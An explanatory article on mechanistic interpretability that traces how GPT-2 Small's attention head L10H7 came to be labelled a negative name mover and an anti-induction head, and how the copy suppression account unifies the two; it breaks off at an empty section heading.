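# How the label given to an attention head depends on the text used to study it: the case of copy suppression

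## Attention heads, their labels and the tools used to study them

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network, often give a single head a short label for what it does, such as "induction head" or "name mover head". There are now so many labels that *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a four-stage framework to sort them.

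Researchers have given one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting both from zero), two labels based on its behaviour in two different tasks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences in which one person gives something to another. They found that L10H7 lowers the model's score for the correct name, and called it a negative name mover head. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the same head lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition, which fits the label "anti-induction head". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, argued that both behaviours come from one mechanism, and tried to describe what the head does across the model's whole training distribution. By their measure, the description accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

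### How a head reads, attends and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials to give the model's probabilities for the next token.

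A head acts at one position, the destination, and draws on that position and the ones before it, the sources. Write x_i for the state at destination i and x_j for the state at source j. The head first gives every source a score and passes the scores through a softmax, so that the attention weights are positive and sum to one:

a_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head)

It then multiplies each source state by a second matrix, adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights, and puts the sum into the state at the destination:

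h_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

"Reading", "attending" and "writing" are shorthand for these multiplications. McDougall and colleagues use the phrase "All's fair in love and" as their standing example. In it, L10H7 attends from "and" (the destination token) to "love" (the source token). The head computes a vector from the state at "love" and adds it to the state at "and".

W_QK is the central matrix of the QK (query and key) circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV is part of the OV (output and value) circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends. Elhage and colleagues show that researchers can study the two circuits separately. For example, they can run the model once to record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the QK circuit has no further effect, so the head's contribution comes from the OV circuit alone.

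| Matrix | Shape | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d | turn a state into a query, a key or a value |
| W_O | d × d_head | turns the head's weighted sum of values into a vector for the residual stream |
| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | d × d | scores a destination state against a source state |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | d × d | maps a source state to the vector the head writes |
| W_E | d × vocabulary | turns a token into its starting vector |
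| W_U | vocabulary × d | turns a final state into logits |
| W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | vocabulary × vocabulary | attention score for every pair of destination and source tokens |
| W_U W_OV W_E | vocabulary × vocabulary | effect of attending to each token on every token's logit |

In GPT-2 Small, d_head is 64, so each head works in a small subspace of the model's 768 dimensions. The table follows Elhage and colleagues in treating states as columns. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) treat them as rows in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Their W_QK is the same as the one here, but their other weight matrices, including W_OV, are transposed, which matters when copying formulas between the two works.

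A person can interpret only the last two rows. The entries of W_QK and W_OV refer to directions in the model's internal space that have no names. Once a researcher multiplies out to the vocabulary, each row and column stands for a token. Column "love" of the OV table lists the effect on every logit when the head attends fully to "love", and the diagonal entry is the effect on the logit of "love" itself. The diagonal entries are large and positive for a head that copies, and large and negative for a head that suppresses what it attends to. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. The tables are an idealisation for a head in layer 10, because by then the state at "love" holds the additions of ten earlier layers as well as the token itself.

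A head that writes the vector h adds the dot product u_t · h to the logit of token t, where u_t is the token's unembedding vector, its row in W_U. The logit rises if h points along u_t and falls if h points the opposite way. If the dot product for " love" is −3 and the logit of " war" doesn't change, the odds of " love" against " war" shrink by a factor of e³, about 20. Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling each state before the model uses it. Researchers fold most of the operation into the neighbouring weights, but a scale factor remains that varies from position to position, so raw dot products compare tokens fairly at one position and less fairly across positions.

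### Measuring what a head does

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the model's remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate state to get a provisional prediction. At "and" in "All's fair in love and", the lens applied just before L10H7 shows " love" as a strong candidate, although the correct continuation is " war". Applying the same matrix to a single head's output gives that head's own contribution to each logit.

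That contribution is the head's direct effect, meaning the change its output makes to the logits without passing through later components. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the final state is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward blocks, so multiplying it by W_U gives a sum of logit contributions. If L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of " love" by 3, its direct effect on " love" is −3, whatever later layers do in response. Wang and colleagues use the term slightly differently. They measure direct effect by swapping in a head's output from another sentence while freezing all other heads, but they let the feed-forward blocks recompute, so part of what they count as direct passes through later layers.

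A head's direct effect can miss much of what the head does, since later components may also use its output. For L10H7, it misses little. McDougall and colleagues removed the head's different paths in turn on OpenWebText, a public replication of GPT-2's training data. Removing the direct path raised the model's average loss (the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token) by about 0.010, and removing the indirect paths raised it by about 0.0016.

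Researchers remove a component from a model by replacing its output with another value. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over some reference text. They found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the usual average value. If a head writes "John" on one sentence and "Mary" on the next, the average preserves the information that the head is writing a name, but not which name.

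The reference text therefore determines what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical form as their task sentences but with three unrelated names. One name always occurs twice in the task sentences, and averaging over those would have preserved that regularity. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that switching between zero, mean and resampling ablation (which substitutes the output from another input) may change which components a researcher finds for the same model and task.

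To express how much an ablation changed the model's prediction as a whole, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the original distribution P and the altered distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_t p_t log(p_t / q_t)

with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. As an invented example, let a model give " war" 0.6 and " love" 0.4, and let an ablation reverse the two numbers. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln(2/3), or about 0.08. Had the change run the other way, from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4, the figure would have been the same. KL divergence thus measures how much a head alters the output and is silent on whether the alteration helps. Loss measures the help.

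### The IOI task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the narrow task on which L10H7 got its first label. The model receives a prompt like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John". Choosing the name that has occurred only once solves the task.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. A typical template is "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to A", where the final A is the answer. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words, all one token long so that positions line up across prompts. They also used versions with the first two names swapped, so that a fixed position would not reveal the answer.

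Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The logit difference is useful for studying heads because it also splits into a sum. Apart from the layer normalisation factor, a head that writes h contributes (u_correct − u_repeated) · h, so one can rank all 144 heads by how far each pushes the model towards the correct name or away from it.

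The logit difference does not measure a head's effect on words other than the two names, although much of the probability went to those words, since the correct name received only 49% on average. A head that raises the logits of both names equally scores zero. A negative score can come from lowering the correct name's logit or from raising the wrong one's, and to tell these apart a researcher has to look at the two dot products separately, as Wang and colleagues did.

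### What a label claims

It is more useful to treat an attention head's label as a claim than as a name. The claim has four parts: which inputs the head acts on, where it attends, what it writes, and which text the first three are supposed to hold for.

The name mover heads of the IOI study show how a label gets filled in. They act at the end of the prompt, where the model must produce a name. They attend to earlier names, mainly the correct one, which receives 0.59 of their attention on average. Their output raises the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this effect by passing the state at a name token through each head's OV matrix and checking whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. These results are decent evidence for the first three parts of the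 label, on prompts from the 15 templates. The test covered only names, so it doesn't show whether the same heads copy verbs in a news story or variable names in a program.

Some labels don't cover even the first three parts. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, calls a head "positional" if its highest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position is the token just before or just after. The rule is exact enough for anyone to check on new text, but it covers only attention, so two heads could both meet it and still produce quite different outputs.

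Labels usually leave out the fourth part, the text on which the head was studied. A paper normally describes its dataset in the methods, but later work cites the label. For instance, *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises copy suppression as reducing the prediction of a token that has appeared earlier in the context. The summary omits both the text used to establish this and a condition on the inputs, that earlier layers must already be predicting the token.

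There are exceptions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which looks for heads that help a model tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, acknowledges that it tested their role in disambiguation only on the original set of sentence pairs. It adds that such heads in the smaller of its two models, with 14 million parameters, may be specialised for some lower-level function that happens to help with the task. In February 2023 Chris Olah, a co-author of the *Mathematical Framework*, added a comment to that work noting that the IOI circuit had so far been analysed only on a "narrow sub-distribution".

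Omitting the range of text from a head's label matters if heads behave differently on different text, and there is some reason to think they do. Induction heads got their label for completing patterns. After a sequence A B … A, they attend to B and raise its logit. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output instead signalled where the repeated name had first occurred. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), which scores heads by whether they help or hinder a model on a task, suggests that individual heads may have no context-independent role at all, because what one head does depends on the configuration of the others. This is a tentative reading of how the scores vary, and it may not hold for every head. Still, a label without a stated range of text is hard to refute, because if the head does something else on a cooking blog, it is unclear whether the label was meant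 to cover that text.

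## How two narrow tasks gave the same head two labels

Wang and colleagues came across L10H7 while looking for the heads that allow GPT-2 Small to complete IOI sentences. They worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that directly change the logits of the two names. Their final account has 26 heads, two of which, L10H7 and L11H10, make the right answer less likely.

### How L10H7 became a negative name mover

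To find the heads with a direct effect, Wang and colleagues used a technique they call path patching. Each trial needs a pair of sentences. One is an IOI prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The other has the same form but three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so it has no single correct answer. For each head, the procedure is as follows:

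1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with all heads frozen at their stored outputs, except that the head under study gets, at the last position, the output it produced on the other sentence.
3. Compare the resulting logit difference with that of the untouched model.
4. Average the change over more than 200 pairs.

The swap removes any information about John and Mary from the head's output. If the logit difference falls, the head was helping the model choose John, and if it rises, the head was hindering that choice. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Swapping L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 caused a large fall, and these were labelled name mover heads. Swapping L10H7 or L11H10 caused a large rise.

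A rise in the logit difference does not show how the head produces it, so Wang and colleagues next looked at attention. For the name movers, they compared the attention each name received with how far the head's output pointed along that name's unembedding vector, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to the names, but their output points away from the unembedding vector of the name they attend to.

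Finally, "Interpretability in the Wild" repeated the copying check that the name movers had passed, but with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. A name in the top five was now, in effect, one of the five tokens that the head lowers most when it attends fully to that name. This happened in 98% of cases for the negative heads, compared with 12% for an average head. The paper then named the two heads negative name movers.

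The copying check seems to be the strongest evidence for the label because it simulates the attention, so it doesn't depend on the rest of an IOI sentence. But as with the name movers, it covered only names, even though the same multiplication works for any token in the vocabulary.

On IOI prompts, the label describes a real effect. When everything outside the 26-head circuit is mean-ablated, the average logit difference is about 3.1. Removing both negative heads as well raises it to 4.07. Removing only L10H7 gives 3.27, and removing only L11H10 gives 3.13. The two heads therefore seem to overlap in what they do, and a test that removed one head at a time would have made both look unimportant.

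Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge", which avoids a very high loss when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives one a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.01 if that name is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. A head that lowers the probability to 0.90 changes these losses to 0.11 and 2.3. This raises the loss by about 0.1 when the name is right and lowers it by 2.3 when the name is wrong, so hedging reduces the average loss if the name is wrong more than about 4% of the time. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 Small ranks the wrong name higher only 0.7% of the time. If hedging is the reason these heads exist, the benefit probably comes from other text.

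### Heads that work against repetition

Researchers at Anthropic had found similar heads in other models earlier the same year. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence, so that the definition could be applied to models too large to analyse weight by weight. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so a model can predict the second half only by finding the matching place in the first. On ordinary text, a head that attends to plausible earlier words and copies them could be mistaken for an induction head.

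They scored each head on two properties, averaging over ten examples. The prefix matching score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token right after the current token's earlier occurrence. The copying score measures whether the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, and an induction head has to do both.

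Heads with a positive prefix matching score usually had a positive copying score too. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives the exceptions a single entry in a list of curiosities. It reports that Anthropic's full-scale models with more than 16 layers have a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. It calls them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and does not explain what they do. The copying scores are somewhat uncertain because Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left a start-of-sequence token out of the test, which they note gave some heads anomalously low scores.

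McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. None of them is L10H7, because they were found in models with 24 and 40 layers, and GPT-2 Small has 12. The first evidence that L10H7 behaves the same way is in an appendix to the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and measured how much each head's output raised or lowered the logit of the token due next. Most of the name movers raised it, and the negative name movers lowered it. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads do something beyond the IOI task but kept the names.

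The paper that gave L10H7 its first label therefore also contained the evidence for the second.

### Why neither task can decide between the labels

Under both labels, the head writes a vector that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to. The labels differ in where the head attends. A negative name mover attends to names, and an anti-induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In both cases, the researchers inferred this from where the head attended on their own prompts, but many different rules could produce the same attention pattern.

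One such rule covers both tasks. The head may attend to any earlier token that the preceding layers already predict, whatever kind of token it is and for whatever reason they predict it. There are then three hypotheses to compare:

- **Name hypothesis:** the head attends to earlier names, above all the one that correctly completes the sentence, and lowers their logits.
- **Anti-induction hypothesis:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and lowers its logit.
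- **Prediction hypothesis:** the head attends to earlier tokens that the preceding layers already predict, and lowers their logits.

In the IOI prompt about John and Mary, two name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "John" before layer 10. "John" is a name, the right answer, already in the text, and predicted by the model. The name hypothesis and the prediction hypothesis therefore both imply that L10H7 will attend to "John" and lower its logit.

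More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show whether the head has the same effect on words that aren't names. Fifteen templates, two orders for the opening names and 9,900 ordered pairs from a list of 100 names give 297,000 prompts, even before the place or object is changed. In every one, the right answer is a name that has already occurred. A sample this large can give a very precise estimate of the head's average effect, but only for prompts of this kind.

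In the 0.7% of prompts where GPT-2 Small prefers the repeated name, however, the correct name and the predicted name differ. These cases could distinguish the hypotheses, but an average over the whole set hides them. Wang and colleagues also built sentences that make the error common. Adding a remark about the person who should receive the object, such as "John was tired" in the prompt above, makes both names occur twice, and the model then ranks the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. Their error rates describe the model as a whole. Splitting L10H7's contribution on these sentences by which name the model preferred would have been an easy way to test the name hypothesis.

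Repeated random tokens have the same weakness, but the two hypotheses they cannot distinguish are the anti-induction hypothesis and the prediction hypothesis. Once the repetition starts, the only token the model has good reason to predict is the one that came next in the first half. That token is always in the text already and follows an earlier copy of the current token. The two hypotheses therefore imply the same output wherever the model has picked up the repetition.

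### Three prompts that separate them

The hypotheses are easy to tell apart outside the two tasks. The table compares them on an IOI prompt and three other texts. McDougall and colleagues found the cocaine text in OpenWebText. The last two texts are invented, and the final row uses ordinary words in place of random tokens.

| Text so far | Name hypothesis | Anti-induction hypothesis | Prediction hypothesis |
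|---|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | lowers "John" | lowers "the" | lowers "John" |
| "… successfully stopped cocaine and" | leaves "cocaine" alone | leaves "cocaine" alone | lowers "cocaine" |
| "John met Mary at the station and bought a cup of" | lowers "John" and "Mary" | leaves both names alone | leaves both names alone |
| "lamp seven copper river lamp seven" | leaves "copper" alone | lowers "copper" | lowers "copper" |

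The entry for "the" in the first row takes the anti-induction hypothesis literally. The current token is "to", which was followed by "the" earlier in the prompt, in "went to the store". An anti-induction head should therefore act on "the" at the end of this prompt, not on "John". Many of the 15 templates contain the same "to the". The IOI results therefore count against anti-induction as a full description of L10H7, just as the random-token results count against the name label.

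In the cocaine text, the model's early prediction is a second "cocaine", but the actual next word is "alcohol". McDougall and colleagues list this as a case in which L10H7 reduces the loss by suppressing the wrong completion. The name hypothesis doesn't explain this, because "cocaine" isn't a name. Anti-induction doesn't explain it either, at least in the words quoted, because "and" doesn't appear earlier in them. This is one hand-picked example, so it shows that the head can act on a word like "cocaine" but not how often it does.

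Another text on the same list is "tourist area in Beijing. A university in", where the head suppresses "Beijing". This example fits awkwardly with a hypothesis about people's names, because Beijing is a city. Anti-induction would explain the result equally well, because "in" also came just before "Beijing" the first time. A researcher who had collected only examples like this one could have taken them as confirmation of the anti-induction label.

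The two explanations can be tested on text where the model doesn't predict a name. After "bought a cup of", a language model should predict a word like "coffee", and neither John nor Mary is likely. If L10H7 responds to names, it should attend to both of them and lower their logits. If it responds to predictions, it should do neither. Both names will have tiny probabilities either way, so the test should measure the head's attention and its direct effect on the two logits rather than the change in the model's output.

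This prompt also shows that the original label is incomplete, because "lowers the correct name" has no meaning when no name is correct. Testing the label here requires deciding whether it covers all earlier names or only names that could come next. The second reading is close to the prediction hypothesis. That hypothesis is incomplete too, because it doesn't specify where the attention goes when no earlier token is a likely continuation, and attention weights must still sum to one.

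**Random tokens.** The final row shows the test from Wang and colleagues' appendix, in which the negative name movers lowered the score of the token due next. This counts against the name hypothesis, since a random sample of GPT-2's vocabulary contains few names. It doesn't distinguish between the other two hypotheses.

The IOI task and the random-token task each rule out one of the two labels as a complete description of L10H7, while the prediction hypothesis is consistent with both results. This suggests a single mechanism but doesn't show that there is one, because a head with one rule for names and another for repetition could produce the same results.

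### In defence of the narrow label

Wang and colleagues were trying to explain how GPT-2 Small completes one kind of sentence, not to describe L10H7. "Negative name mover" is a good label for that purpose. It identifies the direction of the head's effect and the word affected, and the measurements support it on sentences from the templates. Wang and colleagues compare such work to the use of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries that hold more widely. The comparison seems fair here, since they later found the same heads operating on random tokens.

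A narrow task also makes some patterns easier to see than they would be in broad text. Each IOI prompt has one right answer, and every position lines up across prompts, so a head that consistently pushes against that answer stands out. In a random web document, a head that lowers a word's logit might be correcting an error or making one, and a researcher would have to look at many cases to see a pattern. Researchers still choose IOI for such reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in known ways, and the results can be compared with earlier circuit findings.

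Olsson and colleagues were more explicit about the limits of their test. They chose to define an induction head as any head that passes the random-token test, and then asked separately what else those heads do. In a 40-layer model, one such head helps to translate between English, French and German. Its prefix matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is 0.20. Another matches lines of invented text that follow the same template.

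This defence has a limit, even within the IOI task. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, partly because other heads took over copying the name. The two negative heads also pushed less strongly against the correct name, and L10H7's contribution became positive. The prompts and the correct name hadn't changed, so if the head's job were simply to lower that name's logit, it should have kept doing so.

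The prediction hypothesis explains at least part of this. The name movers in layer 9 help make "John" a strong prediction before L10H7 acts, so without them the head has less to suppress. Its contribution could become positive if it now lowers "Mary" more than "John", although the logit difference alone can't confirm that. Wang and colleagues wrote that the reason for the compensation was unclear, but suggested that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McDougall and colleagues later reported that the name movers entirely control what the negative heads do on this task.

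A researcher with only a narrow task can therefore still learn something about rival labels by changing the model instead of the prompts. Predictions based on the name label are right for every ordinary run of GPT-2 Small on these sentences, except perhaps a few where the model makes errors, but they are wrong once someone removes the heads that L10H7 responds to.

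## Comparing the same heads across tasks and models

A researcher who doubts a label can score the same heads on a second task. That task should keep the condition that a rival label depends on and change as much else as possible. The prediction hypothesis applies when the model already predicts a token that occurred earlier in the text. IOI prompts and repeated random tokens both meet this condition but have little else in common. If the heads lower whatever the model predicts, those with a strong effect on one task should also have a strong effect on the other.

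Wang and colleagues made this comparison only within GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues extended it to heads from several families of models.

### Scoring heads on both tasks

McDougall and colleagues had reason to expect a link between copy suppression and anti-induction. On a repeated sequence, induction heads write a prediction of the next token into the residual stream. A copy-suppressing head in a later layer would then attend to the earlier occurrence of that token and lower its logit. It would therefore look like an anti-induction head even if it could not find repetitions by itself.

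A head's score on each task is the negative of its direct effect on the logit of the correct token. If the head writes h and the correct token is t, the score is −u_t · h, apart from layer normalisation. On IOI prompts, t is the name that completes the sentence. On random tokens, t is the next token in the repeated sequence. If the correct name is "John", a head that lowers its logit by 2 scores 2, and a name mover that raises it by 2 scores −2. Unlike the logit difference, the score does not include the head's effect on the logit of the wrong name.

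The heads came from GPT-style models, EleutherAI's open Pythia research models, and SoLU models, which use a different activation function in their feed-forward blocks. McDougall and colleagues plotted each head's score on one task against its score on the other. The scores were strongly correlated among heads with two positive scores, meaning those that lower the correct token on both tasks. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, they report that L10H7 scored higher than every other head on both tasks. Suppressing heads appeared in models as large as Pythia-6B.

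They infer that two behaviours that looked specific to their tasks seem to follow from one algorithm, and that a researcher who studied only one of the tasks might wrongly conclude that the head relies on that task's details.

### What a correlation across heads shows about one head

The correlation describes a group of heads, so the direct evidence about L10H7 is its own pair of scores. These rule out the name hypothesis as a full description of the head, but the appendix to the IOI paper had already done that. The other heads give a reason to think it isn't a coincidence that L10H7 lowers both names and repeated tokens. A single mechanism is a simpler explanation than two unrelated effects, which training would have had to put into the same heads, at similar relative strengths, in models that different groups trained on different data.

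A less interesting explanation is that some heads write larger vectors than others and so get large scores on any task. If so, copying heads that copy names strongly should also copy random tokens strongly. McDougall and colleagues report the correlation only among the suppressing heads, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The correlation may also depend on very few heads. In an invented set of ten heads, nine score 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 on each task, in every combination, so their two scores are uncorrelated. The tenth scores 2 on one task and 1 on the other, which raises the correlation across all ten to 0.99. McDougall and colleagues note that negative heads are rare and call the correlation strong, but they give no coefficient, so it is hard to tell how much of it is due to L10H7 and a handful of similar heads.

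Even a perfect correlation would not show how each head works, because both scores measure what a head writes, not why it attends where it does. Heads that use one rule for names and another for repetition could produce the same plot.

Failing the comparison is stronger evidence than passing it. If a head lowers the correct name's logit on IOI prompts but has no effect on repeated random tokens, it can't be lowering whatever the model predicts. This holds only if the model predicts the repeated token before the head acts, which a researcher can check with the logit lens. If the earlier layers don't predict that token, the head has nothing to suppress, and a low score is weak evidence about what the head does.

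### Heads that suppress on only one kind of text

In both tasks, the token the model predicts is usually the right one, which is often not true in ordinary text. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues replaced the IOI score with a score from OpenWebText. They kept only the positions where the logit lens's top-ranked token had already appeared in the text, and measured the direct effect on that token's logit of attending to its earlier occurrence. This score depends on the model's prediction, not the right answer, so it matches the prediction hypothesis more closely than the IOI score does.

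No head clearly lowered the token on one test and raised it on the other, but some showed suppression on only one test.

A head that acts only on repeated random tokens may be correctly labeled an "anti-induction head". It might find the repetition through its own QK circuit, regardless of what the earlier layers predict. A head that acts only on web text might respond to predictions based on topic or grammar but not to those from induction heads. These are guesses, and McDougall and colleagues say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models they looked at. But the exceptions show that the correlation alone doesn't justify relabeling every anti-induction head as a copy suppressor.

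### GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and Llama-2

The 2023 version of the paper also includes a check on GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, using the weights instead of a second task. For every head, McDougall and colleagues tested whether a predicted token, used as the query, matches an earlier copy of itself better than it matches other tokens. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative effect on the right answer in IOI prompts. The chance of this with two randomly picked heads is about 1 in 24,500. The third head was not among the test's top two. A strongly negative effect on IOI prompts is therefore a good reason to suspect copy suppression but not enough to establish it.

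GPT-2 was trained with dropout and has tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix turns tokens into starting vectors and final states into logits. The Pythia models had neither feature, but McDougall and colleagues still found weaker copy suppression in them, so neither feature is necessary for copy suppression.

Tied embeddings may still make the effect stronger. McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and in GPT models trained at Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings. With tied embeddings, a token's starting vector points towards predicting the same token again, and one theory in their paper is that negative heads form partly to cancel this. The theory can't explain why such heads also form in Pythia, where the embeddings aren't tied.

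The largest models compared were the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The heads that came closest to suppressing strongly on both web text and random tokens were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. They affected the logits much less than the leading heads in smaller models did. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, about seven times as many as GPT-2 Small.

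If they are right, labels for single heads will be less useful in large models. Suppose twenty heads each do a twentieth of the suppression. Removing any one would have little effect, and an accurate label for one would describe only a small part of the mechanism. Some Llama-2 heads also suppress on web text but not on random tokens, which McDougall and colleagues interpret as further specialisation.

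On IOI prompts, the direct effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads no longer fell into one group that promotes the correct name and another that opposes it. McDougall and colleagues infer that Llama-2 does the task differently, perhaps without attending directly to the correct name from the end of the prompt. The label "negative name mover" therefore has no obvious use in these models. Besides making a general behaviour look specific, a narrow task can hide it. A researcher who used only IOI prompts would probably have concluded that Llama-2 had no copy suppression, although it is detectable with the web-text score.

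### "Suppressing heads" that lower the wrong name

Researchers still use IOI prompts to label heads. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through training. Early on, each model prefers the repeated name for a time, so it chooses correctly between the two names less than 50% of the time. In the smallest model, accuracy falls to 32% while the average loss on ordinary text keeps improving. They traced part of the problem to heads that copy the repeated name, and found that a head that makes the model less likely to predict this name becomes active only later.

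To select that head, Dahiya and Blondin took each fully trained model and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over prompts built from the same template. They chose the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This rule could have selected any head that increases the logit difference, including a name mover. The label "suppressing head" is based on their later measurements of where the chosen head attends and what it writes.

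| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Projection of output on that name's unembedding vector | Logit difference, intact and with the head replaced | Accuracy with the head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | −6.2 | 3.79, 1.13 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | −2.1 | 3.09, 1.34 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | −7.3 | 3.23, 1.63 | 99% |

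The Pythia heads have the opposite effect on the task from L10H7. On the prompt in which Mary gives a drink to John, L10H7 lowers the score for "John", the right answer, whereas the Pythia heads lower the score for "Mary". "Suppressing head" accurately describes both, but a reader who knows only the phrase could easily get the direction of the effect on the task wrong.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the change in this one head could repair the early model. They copied only the head's final weights into the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. This closed the gap in logit difference between that checkpoint and the fully trained model by 35% at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen didn't bring accuracy above 50% in either of the two smaller models. The head's contribution to IOI is therefore well established and comes from a change in what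 the head computes, not only from a stronger output.

It is less clear whether these heads do copy suppression. One of the two conditions holds, because "Mary" has already appeared in the text. The other holds if the earlier layers predict "Mary" when the head acts. Alternatively, the heads may lower the score of any name that has occurred twice, whatever those layers predict.

One experiment comes close to distinguishing these descriptions. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the model's first feed-forward block with its output on a matching prompt that has no repeated name. The suppressing head's attention to the second mention then fell to 0.68 in the smallest model, 0.16 in the middle one and 0.28 in the largest, about a quarter to a half below the values in the table. Its attention therefore seems to depend partly on information about the repetition. But the replacement could also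 have changed which name the earlier layers predict, which would affect a copy suppressor too. A better test would use the logit lens to read the prediction just before the head, and compare prompts on which "Mary" is ahead with prompts on which "John" is.

Dahiya and Blondin did not test L8H9, L12H12 or L11H0 on text outside the IOI task. They used a sample of the Pile, Pythia's training data, to measure the whole model's loss. They also wrote 34 IOI sentences with more varied wording, but in those they changed the model's state at the second mention of the name, not the output of the suppressing heads. They appropriately restrict their detailed account to the naming task in the three main models and leave natural text as a separate question.

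They found a suppressing head on another task, but they had selected that head for the task. The task's prompts give the capitals of two places and then call for the first capital again. Scoring the three IOI heads on the same prompts would have been a good second test. The competing capital appears only once, so a head that acts on repeated names should not affect it, while a copy-suppressing head should lower its logit whenever the earlier layers predict it.

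*Detection Without Suppression*, a related ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports the same early fall in IOI accuracy across 15 training runs. It uses the original IOI study's term "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, the repeated name. In GPT-2 Small, these heads mainly steer the name movers' attention away from that name, which differs from what L10H7 does. In the workshop paper, the S-inhibition heads have little measurable effect during the fall, but by the end of training they contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers.

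The information these heads need seems to be available before they use it. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, classified names as repeated or not with 99% accuracy at a point when Pythia 160M chose the right name only 41% of the time. The same kind of probe reached about 89% on an untrained network. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence for a label, since it can succeed when no head uses the information. These results also come from IOI prompts, so they can't show what the heads do on other text.

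A number like L10H7 identifies a head's position in one trained network, and the head at the same position in another network may behave differently. Dahiya and Blondin also studied two versions of GPT-2 Small trained at Stanford. The suppressing head they selected was L10H10 in one and L10H7 in the other, and replacing either made the right answer less likely. In Pythia 160M, L10H7 is one of the heads that copy the repeated name early in training. The Stanford and Pythia L10H7 heads are both different from the L10H7 in OpenAI's model. The stage of training matters too, because the early copying heads in Pythia 160M eventually became helpful.

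### A suppressing head with nothing to detect

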